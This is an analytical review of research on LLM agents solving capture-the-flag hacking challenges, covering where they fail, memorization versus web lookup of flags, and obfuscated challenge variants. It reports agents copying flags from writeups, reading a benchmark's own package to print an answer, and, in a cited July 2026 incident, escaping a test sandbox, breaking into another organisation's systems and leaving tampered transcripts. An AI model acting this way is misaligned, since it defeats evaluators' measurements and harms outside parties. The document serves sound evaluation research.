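GPT-5 made two passes over seven business-logic challenges and succeeded in 11 of the 14 attempts. Suppose these seven include the three business-logic challenges in the Second Look study, which GPT-5 never solved for Bouchari and colleagues. The other four can account for at most eight successes, so GPT-5 must have succeeded at least three times on the Second Look challenges. Its failures in that study would then not reflect a fundamental limit, because the same model solved some of the same challenges in another scaffold.

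By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded in at least four of its six attempts at the three cross-site scripting challenges. A strong enough model can apparently solve these challenges without a browser, unless Codex found or installed one by itself.

The gains from newer models warrant more caution than the GPT-5 comparison. Dhakal and colleagues planted random flags, so no model could have memorized them, but they acknowledge that a model may already know how a public challenge works. They also had to repair about 40 of the challenges, and they raised the spending limit per challenge from $0.75 for GPT-5 to $5 for GPT-5.5. The higher limit matters little, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 challenges for less than $0.75 each.

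Recognition of business-logic flaws still looks weak outside XBOW. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 132 such vulnerabilities from real-world software, and the systems tested on it found only 63 between them. One of the models, GLM 5.2, found 17%. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) gave agents partial credit for reaching checkpoints taken from public writeups. The best of ten models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. The agents did best on common types of challenge and worst where they had to discover something non-standard, as the generalization explanation predicts. But with only ten challenges, it is hard to tell whether the agents did worse on those because they were unusual or because they were more difficult.

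### Reverse engineering, stage by stage

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of where agents fail, tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 reverse engineering challenges, 27 from picoCTF and 61 from NYU CTF Bench. Every model ran in the same scaffold, D-CIPHER with its planner and executors, and had the same disassemblers, decompilers and debuggers.

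The researchers divide the work into eight stages based on studies of how human experts proceed. Simple rules detect the mechanical stages. For example, an agent can't have disassembled a program if it never called a disassembler. For the comprehension stages, a language model judges the log with the flag and the outcome removed, and it must quote a specific step as evidence before giving credit. One of the researchers, with eight years' experience in reverse engineering, labelled 15 runs independently and agreed with 113 of the 120 verdicts. All seven disagreements were about comprehension, and the judge was stricter in six, so the scores may slightly understate what the agents understood.

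The next table gives the percentage of runs that reached each stage. A run can skip a stage and still reach a later one.

| Stage | picoCTF, solved | picoCTF, unsolved | NYU, solved | NYU, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the file type and protections | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Map the program's structure | 6 | 36 | 64 | 82 |
| Understand the control flow | 67 | 82 | 54 | 54 |
| Recognize the algorithm | 77 | 95 | 76 | 46 |
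| Name the algorithm | 41 | 69 | 44 | 21 |
| State what a correct input must satisfy | 59 | 80 | 49 | 19 |
| Build a program that computes the answer | 71 | 92 | 81 | 54 |
| Produce the flag | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Solved and unsolved runs on NYU CTF Bench look similar up to the point of working out the control flow, but 76% of solved runs then recognized the algorithm, compared with 46% of unsolved runs. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that comprehension is the bottleneck on hard challenges. The failed runs had a disassembler, and more than half wrote a program to compute the answer. Only 19% had worked out what a correct answer must satisfy, so many of those programs were probably guesses.

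This evidence is weakened because solved runs come disproportionately from easier challenges. Those challenges may have algorithms that are easier to recognize but also be easier in other ways, so the gap could appear even if recognition wasn't what stopped the failed runs. Comparing solved and unsolved runs of the same challenge would avoid this problem. The picoCTF columns also give reason for caution, since unsolved runs there reached nearly every comprehension stage more often than solved ones. Benkraouda and colleagues suggest that agents solve most picoCTF challenges through shortcuts rather than a full analysis, and they found that some models could recite parts of the flags.

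Even strong evidence that agents fail at comprehension would not show that weak generalization is the cause. An agent may fail to recognize an algorithm because it is unlike anything in the training data, or because the program is so long and confusing that most people would not understand it either. The stages show where an agent stopped, but they do not measure how familiar the challenge was.

The models differed in how they failed. GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, reached the largest share of stages on average (62%) but solved the fewest challenges (45%). The best solver, Opus 4.7, solved 62%. Larger models were not reliably better. Sonnet 4.5 solved 58% and the larger Opus 4.5 solved 52%, but that gap is only five or six challenges, and each model had one attempt per challenge.

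### Raising the limits

Judging by how the runs ended, limits seem to have caused most failures. Of 852 failed runs, 50% ended when the budget ran out and 19% when the planner reached its maximum number of rounds. In another 25%, the agent gave up. GPT-5.3 Codex gave up in 98% of its failed runs. Benkraouda and colleagues relaxed these limits one at a time and reran the failures that each had apparently caused.

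| Change | Failures rerun | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, larger budget | 28 | 14% |
| GPT-5, larger budget | 29 | 10% |
| GPT-5, 50 planner rounds instead of 30 | 9 | 11% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, told to persist | 47 | 15% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, told to persist and not allowed to give up | 41 | 10% |

The rescue rates are between 10% and 15%, or one to seven challenges per row. Benkraouda and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents are limited by competence rather than resources.

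The test may have been too mild. It raised the budget only from $3 to $5, so a challenge that needs $20 of work would fail either way. It also relaxed only one limit at a time, and most of the runs that still failed either used up the larger allowance or hit another limit. GPT-5, for example, ran out of money when given more rounds. A proper test of a competence limit would relax all the limits together, by a factor of ten or more. Larger token budgets have helped agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps.

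The 10–15% could also be too high, because the study has no control in which the failed runs simply get another try under the old limits. Some of it, and conceivably all of it, may be luck. Codex with GPT-5 turned 32% of its failures on XBOW into successes just by trying again, although the two benchmarks are too different for a direct comparison.

The timing of the solves gives some independent support to Benkraouda and colleagues. Across all models, 70% of solves came within two minutes and 85% within five. On NYU CTF Bench, the median solved run took 1.9 minutes and the median unsolved run took 12.2. An agent still running after twelve minutes is therefore usually stuck, and a little more time is unlikely to help. However, the $3 budget also keeps slow solves out of the data. The experiment makes it unlikely that many of the agents were just short of success, but it doesn't show how they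 would perform with a much larger budget, such as $100.

### Prompts and reasoning effort

Changing the instructions did at least as much as raising the limits. Benkraouda and colleagues gave four models four kinds of prompt. The first was D-CIPHER's default. The ledger prompt told the planner to keep a running list of facts and open hypotheses. ReAct again asked for written thoughts, and Reflexion made the model criticise its failed attempts before trying again. On picoCTF the choice hardly mattered, with average solve rates between 85% and 88%. On NYU CTF Bench it did:

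| Model | Default | Ledger | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 48.3% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 33.9% | 46.6% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 27.1% | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 27.6% | 31.0% | 36.2% | 31.6% |

The ReAct prompt raised GPT-5.4's solve rate by 12 points, equivalent to 18% of the challenges it had failed with the default prompt. That 18% is net of any challenges it solved with the default prompt but not with ReAct, and it still exceeds every rescue rate from relaxing a limit. A prompt is part of the scaffold, so some of what looks like a competence limit under the default prompt goes away with better instructions, but most of it doesn't. Of the challenges solved with at least one prompt, 72% were solved with all four.

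ReAct and Reflexion seem to help by changing how the agent spends its turns. With them, agents reanalysed the whole program about once per run, compared with three times under the other two prompts, and submitted candidate flags for checking more often. Successful runs in general similarly moved from reading the program to writing a solver, while failed runs repeated commands and restarted the analysis. This contrast held across models, but it doesn't establish that writing a solver sooner would help. An agent may keep reading because it doesn't yet understand the program well enough to write one.

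More instruction is not always better. With its default prompt, Codex running GPT-5 solved 70 XBOW challenges in each of two passes. When Dhakal and colleagues added detailed security guidance to that prompt, it solved 64 and 58.

Many current models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they think before acting. If the agents merely needed more thought, raising it should help. With Opus 4.7, the solve rate fell from 51.7% at low effort to 48.3% at high and 44.8% at extra-high, but each step is a difference of about two challenges at most, so the decline could be noise. GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex did worse at medium effort than at their baseline settings and best at the highest, where GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 24.1% to 34.5%. That gain is larger than the changes for Opus, but it also comes from one attempt per challenge.

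### Taking away the decompiler

If agents need better tools, removing an important one should hurt their performance. In reverse engineering, the obvious tool to remove is the decompiler. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested the effect of removing it, using 24 challenges from 2025 competitions, in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, a study for a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, and the researchers checked the logs for use of forbidden decompilers or published writeups.

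Of 24 challenges, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved 15 with a decompiler and 17 without one. Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 14 either way. The decompiler made no difference to either agent on 20 challenges. On three of the other four, an agent succeeded only without it. In one of those three, the decompiler's output hid low-level details that the program's logic depended on, and Claude Code found the answer by reading the machine instructions directly. With so few attempts, Claude Code's improvement may be due to chance, but a large dependence on the tool would have been visible.

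Both agents still had a disassembler, which prints machine instructions in readable form, and used it on every challenge. They had mostly used the decompiler to find their place in the program. Eight of the challenges contained a custom virtual machine, a made-up processor with its own instruction set that no ordinary decompiler can handle. Agents solved six of those by writing their own emulators or disassemblers. A capable model can build the tools it needs, so it is risky to assume an agent lacks a tool just because it wasn't given one. The older GPT-4-Turbo, though, solved many fewer challenges when Ji and colleagues removed the module that included its better decompiler, although that module also contained other aids.

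Nishizaka and colleagues also had two people read the logs of the failures, which they sorted by four types of weakness. The counts below are totals of the labels in their results, including those for ChatGPT-5.2 Pro, a third agent that solved 19 challenges. There were 41 failed combinations of agent, set-up and challenge, and one failure can have two labels.

| Weakness | Failures, of 41 |
|---|---|
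| Sticking to a plan that isn't working | 26 |
| Losing track of earlier findings in a long run | 16 |
| Trusting an observation or guess without checking it | 13 |
| Assuming a pattern common in training data | 7 |

The last weakness is the closest to poor generalization, and it is the rarest. But the labels overlap, which probably hides some cases. In one challenge, the designers had changed the meanings of a standard program's instruction codes. Every agent failed, partly because they relied on the standard meanings, while some human teams solved it by consulting the original source code. The researchers labelled those failures as unchecked trust and persistence with a bad plan, but an agent misled by a small change to a familiar standard is also a clear example of weak generalization. Nishizaka and colleagues didn't test the labels by rerunning the agents with a hint or a better memory.

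Familiarity also helped the agents where humans struggled. All of the agents solved four challenges that were disguised versions of known logic puzzles, such as Nurikabe and Kakuro. At least two of these were solved by fewer than 10% of the human teams. The agents did more than recall a published solution, because they had to recognize the puzzles in unusual code, but the puzzles themselves were already familiar to them.

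### Where exploit attempts stall

The hardest stage appears to be different in binary exploitation. In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama tested two agents on 28 challenges from competitions held after the models' training data ended, so published solutions are unlikely to have been in that data. Each agent had up to three 60-minute attempts per challenge, and two experienced people identified the last stage each failed run had completed.

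| Stage reached | Claude Code with Opus 4.6, of 28 | Codex with GPT-5.3, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the vulnerability | 27 | 26 |
| Showed that it could be triggered | 26 | 26 |
| Learned where the program's data sits in memory | 15 | 18 |
| Gained a reusable means of control | 12 | 19 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

The agents here stalled at the third stage, which exists because modern systems place a program's data at random locations. Recognition, the main bottleneck in the Second Look study, was almost never the problem. The agents often tried to skip the third stage and go straight from the vulnerability to the final goal. In other runs, triggering the flaw damaged the program's internal records, and later steps failed for reasons the agent didn't work out. Fujiwara and colleagues think a debugger might help by making this damage visible, but they didn't test that.

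Doubling the time limit to 120 minutes raised Claude Code's total from 11 to 16 and Codex's from 16 to 23. The agents thus solved 29% and 58% of the challenges they had previously failed, far above the 10–15% in the reverse-engineering study. The size of the increase can't explain much of the difference, since that study's increase from $3 to $5 was also substantial. A likelier reason is that these agents had already found the vulnerability and needed time to finish, whereas in many of the reverse-engineering runs the agent had not understood the program. The reruns also gave the agents fresh attempts, again with no control for luck. Even so, Codex's 23 solves out of 28 new challenges with a two-hour limit do not fit the strong form of the generalization explanation, though the hardest challenges stayed unsolved.

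As a second remedy, Fujiwara and colleagues gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts at eight of the hardest challenges. The success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five more challenges. The logs recorded only what the agent had already tried, with no expert hints or new tools, and a scaffold can easily store such a record and pass it on.

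## Checking whether the agent had already seen the solution

Successful runs also need checking, because an agent may have remembered or found the flag instead of solving the challenge. This affects ablations as well as solve rates, since a scaffold that seems to improve an agent's hacking may only help it recall or find more solutions.

An agent may have seen a published solution before the test, in its model's training data (contamination), or may find the flag or a writeup during the test, for instance on the web (lookup). *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026), a paper on testing agents in live competitions, makes the same distinction but calls lookup "cheating". CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls lookup "solution contamination" and points out that it can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model, so its solutions can't be in the training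 data.

Memorized solutions and solutions found during the test need different remedies. New challenges can't be in the training data, but an agent with internet access may still find a writeup posted an hour after the competition. Disconnecting the agent blocks that writeup, but the model may still have memorized solutions to older challenges. The agent may also find answers in the test environment itself. CAISI's agents found one Cybench flag in a configuration file that the evaluators had left accessible by mistake.

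*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) adds that the same model may look up a solution in one run and work it out in the next. Benchmark designers therefore can't promise that scores will be free of lookup, and each tester has to check the runs behind a score.

An agent that has seen a writeup of Dynastic might remember the flag, or only that the solver subtracts each character's position. Remembering the method is closer to skill than remembering the flag, which is useless on any other challenge. Human hackers learn from writeups too, but a remembered method can still make an agent look better at analysing unfamiliar code than it is. The four checks below detect remembered or copied flags much better than remembered methods.

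### Asking for the flag from the description alone

The simplest check for contamination is to give the model a challenge's description, withhold the files and tools, and ask for the flag. The description alone normally isn't enough to work out the flag, so a correct answer almost certainly comes from memory.

Benkraouda and colleagues checked whether the agent had already seen the solutions to their 88 reverse engineering challenges. They counted exact matches with the real flag and partial matches, where the answer shared at least four consecutive characters with it.

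| Challenges | Model | Exact flags | Partial matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF (27) | Opus 4.7 | 7.4% | 25.9% |
| picoCTF (27) | GPT-5 | 0% | 25.9% |
| picoCTF (27) | GPT-5.3 Codex | 0% | 18.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (61) | Best result of any model | 0% | 3.3% |

The 7.4% amounts to two flags. These exact matches are good evidence of contamination, and they fit with Turtayev and colleagues' observation that agents sometimes submitted flags from other picoCTF tasks. The partial matches are weaker evidence, because a four-character overlap is short and many picoCTF flags are readable phrases related to the challenge, so a model could guess part of one. CAISI found that every model it checked had tried to guess Cybench flags from clues in the prompt. None of those guesses succeeded, so the two exact matches are unlikely to be luck.

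With the default prompt, Opus 4.7 solved 25 of the 27 picoCTF challenges. The flags it was able to recite in this test could explain at most two of those solves, and the agent may have analysed even those two programs properly instead of relying on memory.

A failure to recite the flag is harder to interpret, because a model could have learned how to attack the challenge from writeups and still not remember the flag. A flag is an arbitrary string that the model has to remember character by character, and it may appear only a few times in the training data. The method is easier to retain because several writeups may explain it in different words, and textbooks may cover the same technique.

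The test also gives the model fewer cues than a real run does. During a run, an agent sees function names, error messages and unusual constants, any of which might remind it of a writeup that the description alone doesn't. Benkraouda and colleagues found a hint of this on NYU CTF Bench. No model could recite an exact flag, yet models failed some challenges they had previously solved when the researchers changed only the challenges' names. Luck may explain some of those failures, but the result is a good reason not to treat 0% recall as proof that there was no contamination.

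### Allowing web search and reading the logs

To see how much looking up solutions could inflate a score, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and a prompt encouraging its use. The agent began each challenge with one search and could then download any page that looked useful. They ran it on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, allowing three attempts per challenge at about $3 each.

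Web search raised the average solve rate from 12.59% to 24.07%. In 63 of the 71 lookup attempts in the logs, the agent copied a flag from an outside source. In the other 8, it found a writeup and used it to solve the challenge. Many of the sources were obvious, such as GitHub repositories and CTFtime, a website that lists competitions and collects writeups.

In the most striking case, the agent got the flag for a reverse engineering challenge called Insayne without doing any reverse engineering. It read the benchmark's documentation, installed the benchmark's own Python package and listed the challenges in it. It then loaded Insayne and printed the flag, which the package stores with the challenge.

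Lookup could explain the whole improvement. Three models with 180 challenges each make 540 combinations, so the two solve rates correspond to 68 and 130 solves. That is a gain of 62, fewer than the 71 lookup attempts that Lee and colleagues counted. But some of those attempts may have failed or involved challenges that the agent could solve anyway, and ordinary web research may also have produced some of the extra solves.

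Human competitors search the web too, so anyone reading the logs has to distinguish looking up the solution from legitimate research. Lee and colleagues give an example of legitimate research in target_practice, a binary-exploitation challenge where the program reads an address from the user and jumps to it. The agent with web search read general guides to CTF techniques, as a student would, then found a function in the program that prints the flag and sent its address. D-CIPHER without the search tool also solved the challenge this way, so the guides apparently made no difference to the outcome.

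CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists other legitimate uses of the internet found in its logs. Agents mostly went online to install software packages, but they also read documentation and consulted FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers useful in cryptography challenges. Banning all internet access would remove these aids and could make an agent look more brittle than it is. CAISI's compromise for hacking tests is to allow package installation and access to a list of approved websites.

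The 71 lookups are also a poor measure of how much looking up solutions has inflated ordinary benchmark scores, because this agent was told to search. CAISI searched its old Cybench logs for the same behaviour. Its agents were not told to look up solutions, but they could reach the internet through the command line, and their prompts did not forbid looking up flags. CAISI found three solves by GPT-5 and one by o3 that relied on solutions found online, and none by the other models it checked. Hamin and Edelman, who led the write-up, put the share at 0.3% of the Cybench logs and call it a lower bound. GPT-5 and o3 were among the newest and most capable models, so the share may well be higher with later ones.

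Neither result is evidence that the agents knowingly broke a rule. CAISI's *Background* chapter on such cases defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. If an agent copies a flag because its prompt encouraged it to search, the evaluation is still useless as a measurement of hacking skill.

Reading logs can reveal that an agent downloaded a solution from a writeup site, but not that the model remembered the same writeup, because remembering it requires no web request. CAISI used language models to read its logs and warns that they may have missed cases. The models also raised false alarms, especially on CTFs, where flags legitimately turn up in odd places. They became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the official solutions for comparison.

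In extreme cases, the log may be unreliable. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another organisation's systems. Investigators found that the transcripts had been tampered with, and they disagree with the company running the test about whether the agents reached an answer key during the break-in. For ordinary runs, a log is usually good enough evidence of whether an agent looked up the solution, but it is a weak safeguard against an agent that can break out of the test.

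### Telling the agent not to use prior knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried to separate contamination from skill by changing the prompt. They told D-CIPHER not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely on its own reasoning. They kept the tools, the budget and the 180 challenges the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available, so they tested only the other two models.

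| Model | Solves with the usual prompt, of 180 | Solves with the added instruction, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 18 |
| Both, of 360 | 49 | 35 |

The total fell by 14, or 29%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of the agent's success on this benchmark probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions. The experiment can't support a conclusion that specific, because at least three other things could have lowered the score.

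The most serious problem is that the instruction may have suppressed legitimate knowledge. Lee and colleagues meant to rule out remembered flags and writeups, not general security knowledge. But a model could easily interpret "any pre-trained knowledge" as everything it learned in training, including how a standard cipher works. A model that followed this interpretation might avoid naming a familiar algorithm or using the usual attack. It would then solve fewer challenges even if it had never seen any of them before.

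CAISI had a similar problem with its prompts for CVE-Bench, a benchmark where agents attack known vulnerabilities in real software. The prompts used to forbid agents from looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, which seemed to rule out downloading the program's source code, a routine step for human researchers. CAISI now lets agents use the source code but forbids published analyses and exploits. A narrower instruction for CTFs could likewise forbid solutions to the specific challenge and expressly permit general techniques.

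The gap could also be due to chance. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The true probability is probably lower because both sets used the same challenges, but a difference of 14 solves is too small to put much weight on.

The instruction was also meant to discourage the agent from searching the web for solutions. D-CIPHER had no search tool in these runs, but if it could reach the internet from its command line, some of the 14 lost solves may have come from solutions it found online.

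The effect of contamination could also be larger than 29%, since a model may not be able to set aside what it remembers. When it recalls the right attack, it may have no way to tell that the idea came from a writeup. Angulo and colleagues don't accept telling a model not to look up answers as a control, arguing that an evaluation can't depend on the tested system following instructions. The objection applies at least as strongly to telling a model to ignore what it remembers, because a failure to follow that instruction leaves no trace.

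To help separate these possibilities, the experimenter could give the agent the same instruction on challenges published after the model's training ended. If the solve rate fell by a similar proportion, the instruction must be suppressing ordinary skill. If it held steady, contamination would be the better explanation for the fall on the old challenges. The test would need many new challenges, because these agents solve so few in live competitions that a fall of a third would be hard to detect.

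He and colleagues misreport both of these experiments in their survey. In the 71 lookups, the agents found the solutions on the web during the test, but the survey calls these "memorization events" in which agents retrieved flags from training data. It also says the mean success rate dropped by 29% once these events were excluded, when the 29% comes from separate runs with a different prompt and no search tool. Treating lookups as memorization makes Lee and colleagues' evidence of contamination seem much stronger than it is. It also points to the wrong remedy, since even a model whose training ended before the challenges were published could have downloaded the flags.

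### Tracing each flag to its source

The remaining approach is to search the log of a successful run for where the flag first appeared. The EnIGMA paper used an early version of this. Benkraouda and colleagues report that it looked for runs in which the agent submitted the flag in a single step or without any analysis, and separately tested the agent on challenges released after the model's training cutoff. They object that the first test catches only the most blatant recall, since an agent that remembers the flag but inspects a file or two first will pass. The second test compares different challenges, so a lower score on the newer ones may only mean that they were harder.

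EnIGMA's developers also noticed that models sometimes invent the output of their tools, a behavior they call soliloquizing. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration testing, describes models writing a thought, a command and what looks like the command's output in a single reply, although no command has run. The invented output may include the contents of a file or even the flag. The analysis treats this as a hidden form of contamination.

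It is reasonable to infer that the model memorized the solution when its invented output contains the correct flag and nothing earlier in the run revealed it. But a model can also invent output without having memorized anything, because it has learned to continue text, and in a log a command is usually followed by its output. When the invented file or flag is wrong, the better explanation is that the scaffold let the model keep writing after the command. A scaffold that cuts the reply off at the end of the command would prevent the invented output, but the model would still have any flag it had memorized.

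Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) went much further in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, using a tool called CTF-Abacus. They collected 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF, Cybench and a small benchmark called CTFTiny. Every model ran in D-CIPHER with a limit of $3 per attempt.

CTF-Abacus first merges the planner's and executors' logs into one sequence of commands and outputs. Simple rules then find where the flag first appears and record whether it came from the test environment, an outside source or the model's own reasoning. Next, a language model looks for the first step that actually attacked the target. If the flag appeared in the target's output after such a step, CTF-Abacus counts the run as a genuine solve. If no such step came before it, the exploit counts as undemonstrated. Milner and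 colleagues had two judges from different companies label every run, and people reviewed all 127 flags that had first appeared in a model's reasoning.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The table shows where they came from. The counts of 770 and 8 were calculated by subtracting published figures.

| Where the flag came from | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after a demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
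| The model's reasoning, which worked it out | 115 | 10.9% |
| The environment, exposed without a demonstrated exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| The model's memory | 9 | 0.9% |
| An outside source, by lookup | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked from the run's context, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share with a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% to 87%, depending on the benchmark. Very few of the rest were memorized. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, reviewers judged that the model had derived 115 and recalled 9. In the Dynastic challenge, for example, a model can derive the flag without running a command that prints it. After reading the program and the encrypted message, the model can use its written reasoning to subtract the positions, then submit the result, which solves the challenge.

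Milner and colleagues label the other 171 flags without a demonstrated exploit "unsupported." In 151 of these cases, the flag was exposed, meaning the agent could read it without carrying out the intended attack. A badly packaged challenge might leave the flag in an open file or as plain text inside a program. On a challenge called robust_cbc, all six models recovered an exposed flag. An agent can print such a flag without much skill and without having memorized it.

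The exposed-flag category contains some errors. CTF-Abacus has no official solutions, so the judge has to infer what counts as a real attack, and on a trivial challenge the intended solution can look like a shortcut. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 verdicts without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves but only 86.7% of the undemonstrated exploits. Even with errors on this scale, exposed flags would still far outnumber the 17 recalled or looked up.

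In two of the 17, the agent couldn't reach the challenge and fell back on a known solution. In an InterCode-CTF task, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to download a program, but the machine couldn't find the server. The agent searched the local files without success, then stated that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the flag. In a Cybench web challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target either, so it went to the organisers' public GitHub repository, found the writeup and copied the flag. A tester who looked only at the scores would have counted both runs as ordinary solves and missed that the agent had skipped the challenge and that the environment was broken.

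Simpler detectors don't work well. Milner and colleagues tried classifying flags by the command that first produced them, but this marked 28.2% of the flags backed by an exploit as suspicious and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. The same command can play different roles in different runs. Searching a program for readable text, for example, may be a sensible step in analysing it, or it may immediately print an exposed flag. This is another reason to doubt EnIGMA's quick test for runs without analysis.

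Counting only demonstrated exploits lowers every model's solve rate by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. That standard is too strict a measure of skill, because the models had worked out 115 of the 286 flags it removes. The drop varies far more between benchmarks than between models, from 11.4 points on CTFTiny to 29.8 on InterCode-CTF, as we would expect if most unsupported flags come from how people built the challenges.

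Removing a few faulty challenges wouldn't solve the problem, though. Only five challenges exposed their flag to all six models. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, a third had both supported and unsupported solves, even after Milner and colleagues gave credit for derived flags. On the same challenge, one model may attack the target while another finds the exposed flag first.

Given these results, remembered flags are unlikely to explain much of recent models' high scores on these benchmarks. The results also cast doubt on the idea that remembered flags caused most of the 29% drop that Lee and colleagues found. If they had, we might have expected more than 9 cases among 1,056, although the models and most of the challenges were different.

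The count of 9 is probably somewhat too low, because a model that remembers a flag can still write out a plausible derivation that ends in it, and a reviewer would have trouble telling this from real work. Remembered methods are a bigger gap in the check. If an agent recalled a writeup, followed it step by step against the live target and read the flag from the output, CTF-Abacus would record a genuine solve, because the agent did carry out the attack. Some of the 770 flags backed by an exploit may have been obtained this way, but reviewers can't tell from the logs how many.

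## Altering a challenge while keeping its vulnerability

A log doesn't always show whether the agent remembered an attack or worked it out, so another test is to change the program. If an agent solved Dynastic because the code resembled something in the model's training data, it should have more trouble with a variant like the one described at the start, where the code looks different but the cipher is the same.

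Software engineers have long tested compilers in a similar way. They rewrite a program without changing what it does, compile both versions and check whether they behave differently, which would reveal a compiler bug. The general method is called metamorphic testing, and Honarvar and colleagues believe they were the first to apply it to CTFs.

### How Evolve-CTF makes a family of variants

Their tool, Evolve-CTF, turns one Python challenge into a family of 24 versions. It can rename things in the program or leave the names alone, insert one of five kinds of useless code or none, and obfuscate the result or not. That makes 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 combinations, including the untouched original. The changes are as follows:

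- Renaming gives every variable, function and class in the original program a new name, either unrelated programming terms or random strings in several languages.
- Loop insertion adds nested loops that never run, because the outermost one has a false condition or an empty range.
- Conditional insertion adds if-statements whose conditions are always false, or wraps existing code in an error handler.
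- Function insertion adds functions that do nothing for the program.
- Comment insertion adds plausible but irrelevant remarks in English, or meaningless text in several languages.
- Combined insertion applies all four kinds of insertion in smaller doses. Later insertions can land inside earlier ones, so a useless function may sit inside a loop that never runs.
- Obfuscation passes the program through PyObfuscator, a separate tool that scrambles all the names, encrypts the text strings and compresses the code.

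The inserted loops and conditionals may use variable names from the original program, so an agent can't dismiss them at a glance. As an illustration, take the two lines of Dynastic that turn a letter into a number and then shift it:

```
chi = to_identity_map(ch)
ech = from_identity_map(chi + i)
```

After renaming and loop insertion, they might look like this:

```
queue_token = parse_cache(stack_node)
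while 9 < 4:
    queue_token = queue_token * 31
kernel_frame = merge_socket(queue_token + port)
```

The loop never runs because 9 is not less than 4, and the last line still adds the position to the letter, so the solver still has to subtract the position. Evolve-CTF runs the challenge's known solution on each variant to catch any rewrite that accidentally broke the challenge.

Because the added code makes challenges harder, Honarvar and colleagues needed challenges that models could already solve. They tried models from earlier in 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, on the Python challenges in two benchmarks. The models reliably solved 19 of 20 from InterCode-CTF but only 2 of 18 from Cybench. After dropping five InterCode challenges for technical reasons, they had 16 families. Three require the solver to decrypt something. Ten require a change to the program, such as removing a password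 check or replacing a command that runs hidden code with one that prints it. The other three only require the solver to run a script.

The researchers tested nine models released between June and December 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. They also ran four of them at a high reasoning setting, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted each version five times, so every combination of changes had 1,040 runs (16 × 13 × 5), and the whole experiment had nearly 25,000. The limit of 200,000 tokens per run was far more than the models needed for the originals.

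### Solve rates across the variants

The table gives the share of runs that recovered the flag, without obfuscation.

| Inserted code | Original names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Conditionals | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| All four combined | 64.0% | 55.7% |

Replacing all the names in a program with random strings made almost no difference on its own. This is fairly strong evidence that agents don't solve these challenges by matching the surface of the code, because the renamed program looks very little like the version in a writeup.

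Names did seem to matter once the program contained useless code. Renaming alone lowered the rate by 0.7 points, compared with 7.3 points when loops were also inserted and 8.3 when all four kinds of code were inserted. This is probably because meaningful names help an agent distinguish the real program from the inserted code. The 8.3 is uncertain because the 90% confidence intervals for the two rates with all four insertions overlap, but renaming lowered the rate in all six rows.

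Combining the insertions lowered the solve rate more than we would expect from their separate effects. If each kind of insertion had independently reduced solves by the same fraction as it did alone, the combined solve rate would have been about 82%. It was 64%, even though the combined version uses less of each kind.

Obfuscation had by far the largest effect. Agents solved the obfuscated originals in only 28.4% of runs. When the tool had changed the programs in other ways before obfuscating them, the rate was between 22.9% and 28.8%.

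Even the 28.4% figure makes the agents look better than they are, because three of the challenge families only require running a script. An obfuscated script still runs, so the agent doesn't need to read it. Honarvar and colleagues found that nearly all the models solved every version of these challenges, often without trying to undo the obfuscation. They suggest dropping such challenges from evaluations.

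We can estimate the rate for the other 13 families by assuming that the agents always solved these three:

- 28.4% of 1,040 runs is about 295 solves.
- The three easy families account for 3 × 13 × 5 = 195 of them.
- That leaves 100 solves in the other 845 runs, or about 12%.

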